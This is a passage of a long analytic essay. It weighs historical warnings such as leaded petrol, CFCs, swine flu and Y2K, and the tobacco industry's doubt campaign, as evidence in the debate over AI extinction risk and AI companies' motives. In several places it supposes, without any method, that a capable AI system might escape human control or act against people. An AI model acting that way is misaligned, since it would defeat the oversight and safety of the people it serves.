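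A committee of scientists then spent seven months examining 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers. It found "no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded petrol if it was properly regulated. It also warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease, and urged the government to keep investigating. That verdict was defensible given so little data. The worse failure was that the Public Health Service never did the research, and for the next forty years the industry paid for all the studies.

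The industry's main expert, Robert Kehoe, made a mistake that was hard to see at the time. He compared workers who handled the additive with others in the same factory, found lead in both groups, and concluded that some lead was natural and harmless. Critics replied that the whole factory was contaminated. He then tested farmers in a remote village outside Mexico City and found lead in them too. This seemed to settle the matter, but people had been spreading lead around the world for centuries, so the lead in the farmers was not necessarily natural either.

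Clair Patterson, a geochemist who had measured the age of the Earth, noticed the problem because lead kept contaminating his samples. He compared modern lead levels with those in deep-sea fish, ancient mummies and dated layers of Greenland ice. In 1965 he argued that Kehoe's "normal" level was merely typical. According to Patterson and his colleagues, people then carried about 600 times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors.

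Health was only one of the reasons lead was removed from petrol. Lead ruins catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases, and in 1970 GM announced that it would fit them to its cars. The US Environmental Protection Agency ordered a gradual reduction on health grounds in 1973, partly because it feared that lead would return if engineers found a catalyst that lead did not ruin. The manufacturers of lead additives sued and eventually lost. In 1979 Herbert Needleman reported that children with more lead in their milk teeth had IQs about five points lower on average. He co-wrote the case history, so he is describing his own work and opponents. But other figures in it do not depend on his study. Between 1976 and 1980 the lead used in petrol fell by half, and the amount in the average American's blood fell by 37%.

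According to Shariatmadari's Guardian review (*If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, 2025), Yudkowsky and Soares list this case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, along with Chornobyl, among the many catastrophic risks that people have played down or disregarded. The comparison fits well in one respect, since Midgley claimed that a product was safe without having tested it, and an AI company could do the same.

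The comparison between leaded petrol and AI is weaker in other respects. Doctors had known for centuries that lead is poisonous, so the dispute in 1925 was about the dose, whereas AI researchers still disagree about whether a capable system would act against people at all. Midgley also had an alternative. In 1921 he had driven to an engineers' meeting on petrol containing 30% alcohol and praised it there, although he thought alcohol made from farm waste would be expensive. Finally, the United States could correct its mistake after fifty years, but people who expect AI to cause extinction say there would be no second chance. If they are right, that is a reason to act earlier, but leaded petrol provides no evidence that they are.

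### CFCs and the ozone layer

Midgley also invented chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which replaced poisonous gases in refrigerators and later went into spray cans. They seemed ideal because they hardly react with anything. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that this stability was the danger:

1. CFCs do not break down near the ground, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ozone absorbs much of the Sun's ultraviolet light.
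2. Ultraviolet light there splits the CFCs and releases chlorine atoms.
3. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, which destroys the ozone.
4. The chlorine then gives that oxygen up to another oxygen atom and is free to attack more ozone.

Because the last step releases the chlorine again, a small amount can destroy a great deal of ozone. Their paper in *Nature* got little attention until a press conference that autumn. DuPont, the largest producer, replied that the theory was unproven, but promised in 1975 to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they harmed health by depleting the ozone layer.

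Governments acted before anyone had convincingly measured any loss of ozone. The United States banned CFCs as aerosol propellants in 1978, and the European Community followed in 1979 with a voluntary agreement to limit production, according to the University of Leicester's *Ozone and CFC's*.

The measurement came from Antarctica. For an open day in 1983, Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey drew a graph to show that ozone was no lower than twenty years before. Science in School (2014) reports that the overall level had not fallen, but that he noticed a decline in the spring values. In 1985 he, Joe Farman and Brian Gardiner announced that a hole opened in the ozone layer above Antarctica every southern spring. Molina and Rowland had expected a more gradual loss spread over the globe. Chemists later found that reactions on the particles of very cold polar clouds make chlorine far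 more destructive there. Molina and Rowland were right about the danger and its cause, but wrong about where the worst damage would appear and how fast.

In 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol to limit these gases. Every country has since adopted it, and emissions of many of the gases have fallen, according to a case study for the REF, the British assessment of university research. In *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*, Farman wrote in 1990 that an end to the danger seemed to be in sight "by good fortune rather than good judgement". He was partly right, because the hole gave a visible sign while there was still time to act, but the bans of the 1970s also deserve some credit. The treaty came thirteen years after the warning, whereas effective limits on leaded petrol in the United States took about fifty.

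The 1978 CFC ban was a sensible response to a harm that nobody had observed, which weakens the case of AI-risk sceptics who object that nobody has observed the predicted harm from AI. Still, chemists could test the important reactions in a laboratory and estimate how much CFC gas the industry was releasing. People who warn of extinction from AI can test only parts of their argument.

### Airborne spread of COVID-19

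On 28 March 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) told the public on social media that COVID-19 was "NOT airborne". It believed the virus spread mainly through larger droplets, which fall to the ground within a metre or two, and through contaminated surfaces. It therefore emphasised distance and hand-washing over ventilation.

There was already evidence against this. Earlier that month, 61 people had attended a choir practice in Skagit County, Washington. One of them had symptoms, and up to 52 of the others fell ill, which is hard to explain by droplets that fall so quickly. In July 2020 the physicist Lidia Morawska and the aerosol researcher Donald Milton published an appeal, supported by 239 scientists, to recognise that the virus could spread through the air in a room. They asked for better ventilation, air filters and less crowding.

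The WHO replied within days that it could not rule out such spread in crowded, badly ventilated rooms, but that the question needed more research. Its public guidance described the airborne route more clearly in spring 2021, but did not plainly use the word "airborne" until the end of that year. Its experts had some reasons for caution. The first strains of COVID-19 spread much less easily than measles, the standard example of an airborne disease, and many people who shared a home with a COVID-19 patient never caught the virus. But a virus can travel through the air without being as contagious as measles.

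The delay was shorter than the one over leaded petrol, but it covered most of the worst period of the pandemic. Nobody knows how many infections better ventilation would have prevented. The case resembles childbed fever because opening windows, like washing hands, was an easy precaution that officials could have recommended more strongly while the experts were still arguing.

### Famine forecasts and the bet over metals

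The biologist Paul Ehrlich opened his 1968 book *The Population Bomb* by declaring that the battle to feed humanity was over. He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did. There were severe famines that decade, but they killed far fewer people, and the world's food supply grew faster than its population. New varieties of wheat and rice were already spreading as he wrote, and India's wheat harvest roughly doubled within a few years.

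Ehrlich did not accept that he had been badly wrong. In 2009 he and Anne Ehrlich, who helped write the book, said it had if anything been too optimistic. His defenders add that the alarm encouraged family planning and agricultural research. That may be partly true, but Ehrlich had said no emergency programme could prevent the deaths, so he can't claim that his warning prevented them.

In 1980 Ehrlich accepted a bet from the economist Julian Simon, who thought human ingenuity would keep raw materials plentiful. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose five metals and a notional $200 worth of each. If their total price, adjusted for inflation, had risen by 1990, Simon would pay the difference, and if it had fallen, Ehrlich's side would. The world's population grew by about 800 million, but the metals' inflation-adjusted price fell by more than half, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

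The bet is much weaker evidence against doomsayers than people often claim. Metal prices are a poor measure of hunger, and the result depended partly on the decade. The economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski reran the bet over other ten-year periods since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won most of them. His failed famine forecast is much better evidence against him, because he named the harm, its scale and the decade.

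### The swine flu programme of 1976

In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain of influenza, and one died. The virus resembled the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918–19. Hansen and Tickner explain in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* why officials took it seriously. A new strain often appeared at the end of one flu season and returned as an epidemic in the next, and experts knew of no new strain that had not done so. Two theories about the timing of epidemics also pointed to an outbreak soon.

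In March President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate every American. The flu pandemic of 1968 had cost the country an estimated $3.9 billion, about 29 times as much, and killed some 33,000 Americans. A safe, effective vaccine would therefore have been good value even if another pandemic was fairly unlikely. Officials did not want to wait, because in 1957 most of the vaccine had arrived too late to help.

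The epidemic never came. About 40 million people had been vaccinated by December, when officials suspended the programme because the vaccine seemed to be causing Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By then they had reports of 107 cases and six deaths. The disease affected about one in every 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed.

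Hansen and Tickner count this as a false alarm but doubt that the decision was obviously wrong given what people knew. That seems fair to the decision in March, but less so to what followed. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the virus reappeared. The director of the Center for Disease Control discussed the idea with a few colleagues during a break and rejected it because distributing the vaccine would take too long. The full committee never really discussed it. Later, researchers in England gave the virus to six volunteers, and only four developed symptoms, all minor. Officials carried on even though they knew of this result.

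### Railway madness, GPT-2 and the millennium bug

Sarah Guo, an investor in AI companies, told a DealBook Summit panel that people had once thought trains, electricity and other new technologies would bring "the end of the world". The best support for her remark about trains is probably the Victorian fear of "railway madness". Some doctors thought the speed and jolting of a train could injure the brain and send an apparently healthy passenger into a violent frenzy. Newspapers spread stories of such frenzies, and some railway by-laws required insane passengers to travel in a separate compartment.

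Experts and newspapers did raise a false alarm in this case, but they feared attacks on passengers, and hardly anyone seems to have thought trains would end the world. People's fear of electricity was sometimes well founded. In 1889 a telegraph worker died in public among New York's overhead wires, and angry citizens demanded that the companies bury the wires.

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs, but held back the largest version because it feared that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions in stages and published the full model in November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. AI-risk sceptics have since cited the episode as a case of a company raising a false alarm about its own product.

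They are right that GPT-2 did little harm. But OpenAI had said only that the model might be misused, and the precaution delayed other researchers' access to one model by about nine months. People later used more capable systems for the kinds of deception that OpenAI had described. The warning was also about misuse by people, so its failure is weak evidence about whether an AI system could escape control.

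The millennium bug, or Y2K, is harder to classify because so many people acted on the warning. Many programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so on 1 January 2000 they might treat the new year as 1900. Some commentators predicted power cuts, plane crashes and accidental missile launches. Governments and companies spent years and many billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. Shariatmadari lists Y2K among predictions of catastrophe that proved wrong, but one would expect a quiet New Year whether the repairs had worked or the danger had always been small.

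Other evidence can help to separate these explanations. Before 2000, a programmer could set a computer's clock forward and watch the software fail, so the fault could be observed as well as predicted. At a hospital in Sheffield, a system that still had the fault gave about 150 pregnant women wrong results from Down's syndrome tests. But Italy and some other countries prepared much less than the United States and also had few serious failures. Software repaired by others helped them, but probably doesn't fully explain why they had so few failures. The best interpretation is that the bug was real and worth fixing, but the worst predictions were exaggerated and some of the spending was unnecessary.

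If AI companies adopt strict safeguards and no disaster follows, people will have the same argument about AI. Records of which dangerous behaviour the safeguards stopped, and of what happened at companies without them, would help settle it.

### Side by side

| Warning | Response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol, 1922–25 | No effective US limits for about 50 years | Correct |
| CFCs, 1974 | Partial bans from 1978, treaty in 1987 | Correct, though the worst damage came where nobody expected it |
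| Airborne COVID-19, 2020 | Full official acceptance took over a year | Correct |
| Mass famine, 1968 | Better crops were already on the way | Wrong about scale and date |
| Swine flu, 1976 | 40 million vaccinations | No epidemic |
| Railway madness, 19th century | Separate compartments for insane passengers | Wrong |
| GPT-2, 2019 | Release in stages over nine months | No strong evidence of misuse |
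| Y2K, 1990s | Very large repair effort | Few failures, partly because of the repairs |

These rows can't be used to calculate a success rate, because they are cases that people remember and argue about, and another writer could easily fill a table with only correct warnings or only failures. The rows are useful for comparing how the warnings were supported. The correct ones rested on a known poison, testable chemistry and an outbreak that investigators had traced. But the swine flu warning also had a real virus and a plausible theory behind it, so good support did not guarantee that a warning would come true.

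### Counting alleged false alarms

The first volume of *Late Lessons* included no examples of false alarms. Its editors had invited industry representatives to submit cases of needless precaution, but received none they thought suitable. For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner searched for phrases such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", and interviewed experts from industry, universities and campaign groups. They found 88 cases that somebody had called a regulatory false alarm, and judged that only four of them were.

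A case had to meet two conditions. The authorities must have acted on a suspected risk, and later evidence must give "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk was not there. Sorting the 88 by the verdicts in their list gives these totals:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Destruction of the ozone layer |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones |
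| Authorities never regulated it | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing one risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Swine flu |

Besides swine flu, the genuine false alarms were the American warning labels on saccharin, the long reluctance to approve food irradiation, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize because of a crop disease that turned out to be mild. The saccharin labels were an honest mistake, because saccharin caused bladder cancer in rats and researchers learned only later that the mechanism doesn't seem to operate in people.

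The writers dismissed 28 real risks as false alarms, including global warming, lung cancer from second-hand smoke and asbestos in schools. These errors count heavily against them. Anyone who reads a list of past panics should therefore check each item before accepting the total.

But the figure of four out of 88 depends heavily on how one defines a false alarm. Because no health agency ever restricted the MMR vaccine, the figure excludes the false claim that the vaccine causes autism, which led many British parents to refuse vaccination. If one counts only the cases that Hansen and Tickner call either real or false, 4 out of 32 are false alarms, or one in eight. If one also counts all 11 unregulated alarms as false, the share rises to 15 out of 43, or about a third. That overstates the share, because an alarm can be justified even if no regulator acts. The Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device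 that is one of the 11, injured many women.

New evidence can also change how we count the undecided cases. Hansen and Tickner classed mobile phones as undecided because researchers had too little evidence about long-term use. In 2024 a large WHO-commissioned review found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer, so that warning now looks much more like a false alarm.

How cases entered the list matters even more. Most of the 88 came from four works, all critical of what their authors saw as overreaction. If those authors chose carelessly, a low score reflects their carelessness rather than how often warnings are false. The list also leaves out warnings that nobody complained about and scares that people have forgotten, so it can't show what proportion of all warnings prove false.

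For the same reason, Hansen and Tickner go too far when they conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings. *Late Lessons* selected its missed warnings as instructive examples, while the false alarms had to pass a strict test, so comparing the two numbers means little. The collection also promotes precaution. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* attributes opposition to precaution to vested interests and to scientists who wait for too much evidence. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and they published every verdict so that others could check them.

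Their definition would be of little use for AI, because most AI-risk warnings have not led to binding rules. Even if those warnings all proved mistaken, they would count as unregulated alarms, and the number of false alarms would stay at four.

### A scoring method for ignored warnings

In *Warnings: Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes* (2017), Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy, both former US national security officials, tried to identify correct warnings in advance. In Greek myth Cassandra was a prophet whom nobody believed. Clarke and Eddy studied disasters that an expert had foretold in vain, including Hurricane Katrina, the Fukushima nuclear accident and Bernard Madoff's fraud, and looked for what they had in common. They turned the result into a "Cassandra coefficient", a set of questions in four groups:

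- **The warning.** Has such a disaster never happened before, and does it sound outlandish?
- **The decision-makers.** Is it unclear who is responsible, or is the problem too complex for them?
- **The person who warns.** Is this a proven expert who argues from data and feels personally responsible?
- **The critics.** Do they have careers or money at stake, or do they merely say that it is too early to worry?

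Clarke and Eddy think people should take a warning more seriously the more of these features the case has and the more strongly it has them. They then applied the approach to dangers that had not yet occurred, and chose Yudkowsky as the possible Cassandra for AI. His warning does well on this test because no AI system has ever escaped control on a catastrophic scale, the idea sounds like science fiction, few officials are clearly responsible for preventing it, and many critics of the warning work for companies that sell AI. It is probably weakest on data, because Yudkowsky argues mainly from theory.

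Clarke and Eddy built the method mainly from warnings that came true. To find out whether a feature distinguishes good warnings from bad ones, we need to look for it in both. Ehrlich, for example, would have scored well in 1968, even though his forecast was wrong. He was a respected biologist who used population figures and felt a strong duty to speak. His forecast was extreme, no single government was responsible for the world's food, and some of his critics had economic theories to defend.

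The method may still have a narrower use. It describes why people ignore warnings, so an official could use it to check whether she is dismissing one for bad reasons. If so, she should examine the evidence for the warning. A high score cannot replace that evidence, because a warning can be neglected for every reason on the list and still be false.

### The argument that every prediction of doom has failed

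Epidemiologists warned for years that a new respiratory virus would cause a deadly pandemic, and in 2020 one did. Many AI-risk sceptics argue more broadly from the past that people have predicted the end of the world for thousands of years and every prediction has failed, so this one will fail too. Their premise is false if predictions of disasters short of extinction count.

If "doom" means human extinction, the premise is true, but it would be true however dangerous the world was. Suppose there were a thousand planets like Earth, and on half of them people had ignored a correct warning of extinction. Everyone on those planets would be dead. People on the other planets would look back and find that no such warning had ever come true. Survivors will always find this record, so they can't use it to tell whether they have been safe or lucky.

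Past predictions are still useful for judging the people who made them. Shariatmadari reports that Yudkowsky once claimed nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". That forecast failed, which is a good reason to trust his later ones less. But Shariatmadari adds, correctly, that an overconfident "serial doom-monger" can still be right.

Many other AI-risk warnings have not failed, because their deadline has not passed or they have none. In 2023 Hinton said that AI might surpass human intelligence in five to twenty years, so nobody can say before 2043 that he was wrong. Coxon says that AI "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade, and even humanity's survival until 2030 will not refute that claim. Sceptics can fairly complain that such statements are hard to test, but they can't also count them as failed predictions.

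The lack of a record of correct extinction warnings doesn't support AI-risk warnings either, because anyone who predicts extinction can say that nobody would survive to record it. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, on the grounds that it might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. He could have made the same argument. Physicists had a much better answer than the failure of earlier prophecies. Cosmic rays have struck the Earth and other bodies in space at higher energies than the collider's for billions of years, and those bodies are still there. There is no comparable natural evidence about artificial systems more capable than people, so nobody can dismiss the warnings about AI in the same way.

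## Ask who gains from doubt and who gains from alarm

The record of past warnings can't show whether AI-risk warnings are true, so people on both sides often ask what the speaker stands to gain. Those who compare AI companies with tobacco companies are usually thinking of the "tobacco strategy" of promoting the idea that the science of a risk is unsettled in order to prevent regulation of a profitable product. Their opponents answer that AI companies exaggerate the danger because alarm is good for business. Both charges are about motives, which are hard to prove. Historians could prove the tobacco companies' motives because they eventually obtained the companies' own documents.

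### How the tobacco strategy worked

In 1953 researchers at the Sloan-Kettering Institute in New York reported that cigarette tar painted on the skin of mice caused fatal cancers. On 15 December the presidents of four American tobacco companies met at the Plaza Hotel with John Hill, head of the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. Farnam Street's *Merchants Of Doubt* reprints an account of the meeting from the 2010 book of the same name by Erik Conway and the historian Naomi Oreskes. The companies thought at first that they only needed to publicise information they already had, but Hill insisted that they pay for new research and suggested putting the word "research" in the name of their new committee.

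The historian Allan Brandt explains Hill's reasoning in *How a PR Firm Helped Establish America's Cigarette Century*. People know that an advertisement serves the advertiser, but they trust science because it seems disinterested. Hill's firm therefore advised against attacking researchers personally and against simply declaring cigarettes safe. Hill had given up smoking in the early 1940s for his health.

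The campaign that followed had several steps:

1. The companies formed the Tobacco Industry Research Committee and kept to a common line on health, although they still competed for customers.
2. Hill's staff looked for scientists who already doubted the link with cancer, and the industry paid for research into other explanations.
3. The industry stressed questions that nobody could yet answer, such as why some smokers get lung cancer and others do not.
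4. It told editors that responsible journalists had to present both sides.
5. It concluded that there was "no proof" and so no reason to regulate.

The strategy worked because the open questions were real. A scientist who admitted them seemed to confirm that the matter was unsettled. But by the late 1950s executives were acknowledging the evidence in private. Scientific American's *What Can Be Done about Pseudoskepticism?* quotes a 1969 memo in which an executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote that "Doubt is our product".

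The companies also said that smoking was a matter of personal freedom, and they offered voluntary agreements, such as codes on marketing, in place of laws. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* cites a 1989 planning document showing that the companies knew these agreements did not work.

Oreskes (2023), in *Written Testimony Submitted to the US Senate Committee on the Budget*, describes a small group of Cold War physicists who attacked research on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. One of them, Frederick Seitz, had been president of the US National Academy of Sciences. Several had worked with tobacco companies, but Oreskes thinks their main motive was ideological rather than financial, because they believed that regulating business was a step towards tyranny.

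### How historians proved it

For forty years, critics could read only what the tobacco companies published, so they couldn't tell what the companies knew. In 1994 somebody copied a few thousand confidential pages at Brown & Williamson and leaked them. Some reached Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, who gave them to the university's library. According to the UCSF Library, the company sued to remove them and lost. *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995) introduced a series of papers based on this material. Legal settlements in 1998 forced the industry to release millions more pages, and the library's archive began with about 40 million pages.

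In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the leading tobacco companies had broken racketeering law. She wrote that they had "lied, misrepresented, and deceived the American public" for fifty years, as quoted in California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies*. Philip Morris replied that neither the law nor the evidence supported her ruling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. An appeals court upheld the ruling and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to the *Endgame Training Course* from ASH, an anti-smoking group.

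Oreskes and her colleague Geoffrey Supran later used the same kind of evidence to study the oil company ExxonMobil, which had denied misleading anyone and challenged critics to read its documents. They read the documents and compared what the company's scientists told managers with what the company told the public. By the early 1980s the scientists understood that burning oil and gas threatened to change the climate, but executives said in speeches and advertisements that the science was too uncertain to justify action.

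Proving a tobacco strategy means showing that a company knew of a danger, publicly denied it or played it down, and did so to avoid regulation. Press releases can't show what a company knew or why it spoke.

Oreskes became suspicious of the physicists because they were attacking research far outside their own field, and were doing it in business newspapers and magazines instead of scientific journals. Such outward signs would be little help in deciding where to look in the AI debate, because nearly everyone in it, including the people who warn about AI, argues in newspapers, podcasts and popular books.

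### Baum's question about AI companies

In 2018 Seth Baum, who directs a research organisation on catastrophic risks, asked whether companies might spread doubt about superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool* summarises his paper. Baum distinguished intellectual scepticism, which seeks a better understanding, from politicised scepticism, which people express in public to achieve some other goal. He accepted that one statement can have both motives and that politicised doubt might be correct.

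Baum did not predict that AI companies would fund doubt, but he gave several reasons why they might:

- Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Baidu and others were already working on general AI, and could afford a campaign as large as the tobacco industry's. If the technology became very profitable, they would want to protect it from regulation.
- In a survey of 600 technology entrepreneurs, most held views typical of American liberals, except that they tended to oppose government regulation.
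- Many computer scientists already doubted that superintelligence was possible, so a company would not have to invent sceptics. It could use the honest ones.

He thought such a campaign might work even better than the original. The people who know most about AI are often the people who build it, as if tobacco agronomists had studied whether tobacco causes cancer. Nobody can safely test a superintelligence to settle the argument. Several AI companies also own search engines or social networks where the public gets its information.

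Yet in 2018 Baum found nothing comparable to the tobacco industry's campaign. Sceptics were not running advertisements, and most of them argued politely. Of 45 projects to build general AI, only two dismissed concerns about its risks. There were hints of politics, however. Some academics seemed to play down grand claims because exaggerated promises had led to funding cuts in the past. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook and Eric Schmidt of Google's parent company had also expressed doubts about superintelligence. Baum criticised the psychologist Steven Pinker for reasoning badly about the subject, but acknowledged that nobody had documented Pinker's motives.

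Baum also mentioned that companies might instead express concern to look responsible and escape regulation. That was perceptive, but it makes his account hard to test, because a company could be trying to avoid regulation whether it denies the danger or announces it.

### What AI companies have done since

AI companies and investors have since put money into the dispute, mostly through American elections. In August 2025 Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state laws on AI, started with more than $100 million in pledges from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's AI safety bill. Meta set up funds of its own. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group that supports candidates who want safeguards. The AI companies lack the kind of united front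 that Hill thought essential for the tobacco companies on health.

Most of this spending is not politicised scepticism in Baum's sense. Leading the Future has argued mainly that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies and help China. Someone can believe that and still think AI is dangerous. The argument resembles the tobacco industry's appeal to freedom more than its claim that there was no proof of harm.

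Marc Andreessen, a founder of the investment firm, is closer to what Baum had in mind. In a 2023 essay he dismissed the idea that AI might decide to kill people, and said it was no more likely to come alive than a toaster. Two years later his firm was funding the campaign against regulation. He has a clear financial interest, but he may believe what he wrote. Nobody has published private papers in which he admits the danger, as the tobacco companies did in the papers that proved the case against them.

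OpenAI has become less keen on regulation. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate for an agency that would license the most capable models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before releases would be disastrous. In 2022 OpenAI had told European Union officials that GPT-3, its language model at the time, was not in itself a high-risk system, according to documents that the European Commission later released. This was ordinary lobbying, and the claim was defensible for such a limited model, but it shows that a company can call for regulation in general while resisting a particular rule.

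Social media companies have used the same argument as the tobacco companies. Kayser-Bril (2026) reports in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that, in a March 2026 trial over whether Meta and YouTube had designed addictive products, the companies' experts said the evidence was too weak to blame them. Whether or not the experts were right, a company can plead uncertainty about its social network and say something quite different about AI.

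### What Oreskes said about AI

Oreskes discussed AI in March 2025 on *Weaponizing Uncertainty*, an episode of the podcast Your Undivided Attention. The podcast is produced by the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns on the risks of technology. Tristan Harris, one of the hosts, told her that OpenAI had answered former employees' safety concerns by saying that it believed in a "science-based approach". She replied that the phrase made her a little nervous, because a company could use it as an excuse to delay regulation, but that she would need to know who was speaking and what they meant by it.

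That is a much weaker claim than the episode's subtitle, that tech is "recycling Big Tobacco's playbook". Oreskes did call the way some parts of the AI industry resist regulation "really scary and really bad". But she did not say that AI companies secretly knew of dangers they denied, as she had shown tobacco and oil companies did.

She compared AI to the chemical industry. Plastics and medicines transformed daily life, but many chemicals did harm because governments regulated them too little. She said DuPont knew long before the public did that PFAS, a family of very persistent chemicals, might be harmful and were spreading everywhere. The chemical industry seems a better comparison for AI than cigarettes, which bring few benefits to set against their harm.

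She recommended copying the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which set dates for governments to review the evidence and then tighten or loosen the rules. She said governments should begin with the least regulation likely to work, and she warned against panic. For AI, she suggested a safety commission that would close after ten years unless lawmakers renewed it. The Center for Humane Technology noted in a correction to the interview that no US federal agency has been created with such an expiry date.

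Oreskes also said that people who sell doubt like to present themselves as Galileo, although they side with very powerful corporations. She advised listeners to ask who benefits from a claim, and applied the question to herself, admitting that she earns a little from her books.

### Companies that announce the danger

The comparison with tobacco fails most clearly on what the companies say about their own products. No cigarette company volunteered in 1953 that its product might kill its customers. Hertsgaard (2026) recalls in *The AI Boom Is a Climate Bust* that in 2015, the year Altman co-founded OpenAI, he said AI would most likely "lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. Kayser-Bril points out that even the nuclear power industry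 always played down the risk of catastrophe.

This openness may not last. Oreskes told the Senate that the oil industry broadly accepted climate science and contributed to it while warming was only a prediction. The industry changed its position in the late 1980s, when scientists had begun to observe the warming and governments were preparing to act. AI-risk warnings are still mostly predictions, so it is too early to say whether AI companies would remain as frank if strict regulation threatened their profits.

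### The charge that alarm is marketing

An October 2026 essay in the British magazine Prospect argues that the public has let the AI industry set the terms of the debate. When Jacob Coxon resigned and Evan Hubinger backed him, journalists assumed that people who build AI must know best and hardly asked where their ideas came from. The essay says that those who promise wonders and those who predict doom are more alike than they seem, because both proclaim the technology's "awesome power".

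In the essay, Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, also criticises "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". She says reporters listen credulously to industry insiders of either sort and ignore critics or treat them as token sceptics. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, warns that regulators who build rules around "a future fantasy" would lose sight of where power really lies. The essay still lists lost jobs, disinformation and stolen intellectual property among AI's present harms, and accepts that malicious people might use AI to disrupt the internet or help make biological weapons.

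Bender's complaint is fair whether or not the warnings are true, and Yampolskiy, who warns of the danger, makes the same point about expertise. But the essay also says the industry's leaders "now seem to believe this myth themselves". If they do, they are mistaken rather than lying, whereas the tobacco executives privately accepted the evidence they disputed in public.

The little private evidence available suggests that Altman's concern was genuine. In May 2015, months before OpenAI existed, he wrote to Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought not, and concluded that someone other than Google should do it first. The email, which became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, suggests that Altman was worried before he had an AI company to promote, although the worry also gave him a reason to start one. We can't tell from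 one email written in 2015 what he believes now.

Kayser-Bril accuses AI companies of talking about future catastrophe to distract governments from present harms. In March 2023 Musk and some other executives signed a call to pause work on new language models, and none of them paused. At the time, European politicians were negotiating the AI Act and worrying about discrimination and deepfakes. By September Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, was repeating the warning about extinction and praising the voluntary rules that American companies had drawn up. Kayser-Bril says von der Leyen then pushed to weaken much of the Act.

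Given the history of tobacco, voluntary rules alone should not impress anyone. But Kayser-Bril has no internal documents showing that distraction was the aim. He thinks it more likely that executives saw the story working and went along with it than that they plotted in secret. The history of the AI Act also fits his account poorly. The Commission's 2021 draft had no special rules for general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT. The law the EU adopted in 2024 did, with extra duties for the most capable models. It was November 2025, more than two years after von der Leyen's speech, before the Commission proposed delaying the Act's main rules for high-risk systems. At first, the alarm seems to have brought these companies more regulation.

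The conduct of AI companies is evidence against the claim that large companies want strict rules because smaller rivals could not afford to follow them. Large companies do usually cope better with the cost of regulation. But a licensing system would have been ideal for keeping out newcomers, and Altman opposed government approval in 2025, when OpenAI was one of the leading companies. Companies that wanted rules mainly to keep out rivals would also have little reason to spend $100 million on defeating politicians who propose such rules.

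### Evidence that some warnings are sincere

People who warn only for gain should stop when warning loses them money. OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 is weak evidence of sincerity, because the model earned nothing and the delay brought publicity. Anthropic's first version of Claude is a better example. Anthropic trained it in the spring of 2022 and, by its own account, used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and won the public's attention, so Anthropic may have given up a great deal by waiting, though any company might hesitate to release an unfinished product.

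Employees who resign usually have more to lose than companies that delay. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers of AI. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. He believed he would lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth, and did not know that OpenAI would later drop the threat. His refusal is strong evidence that he meant what he said, but it isn't evidence about whether he was right.

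The companies can't have invented the warnings, because academics made them first. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described how machines might design ever more intelligent machines, and hoped that they would tell us how to keep them under control. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, a year before OpenAI was founded. Yoshua Bengio, a university professor, has no AI product that his warnings could help sell.

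Academics and campaigners still have something to gain. Yampolskiy acknowledged that he would benefit if his field grew, and a campaign group can raise money from fear. When critics told Harris that he profited from alarm, he answered that the sums were tiny beside the trillions that AI companies might make. That is a good point about the two sides as a whole, but a less convincing one about any individual, since a grant or a successful book can make a career. Critics of the alarm can benefit in this way too. Bender, for instance, co-wrote a 2025 book called *The AI Con*.

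The table lists what each kind of speaker might gain and what a reader could check.

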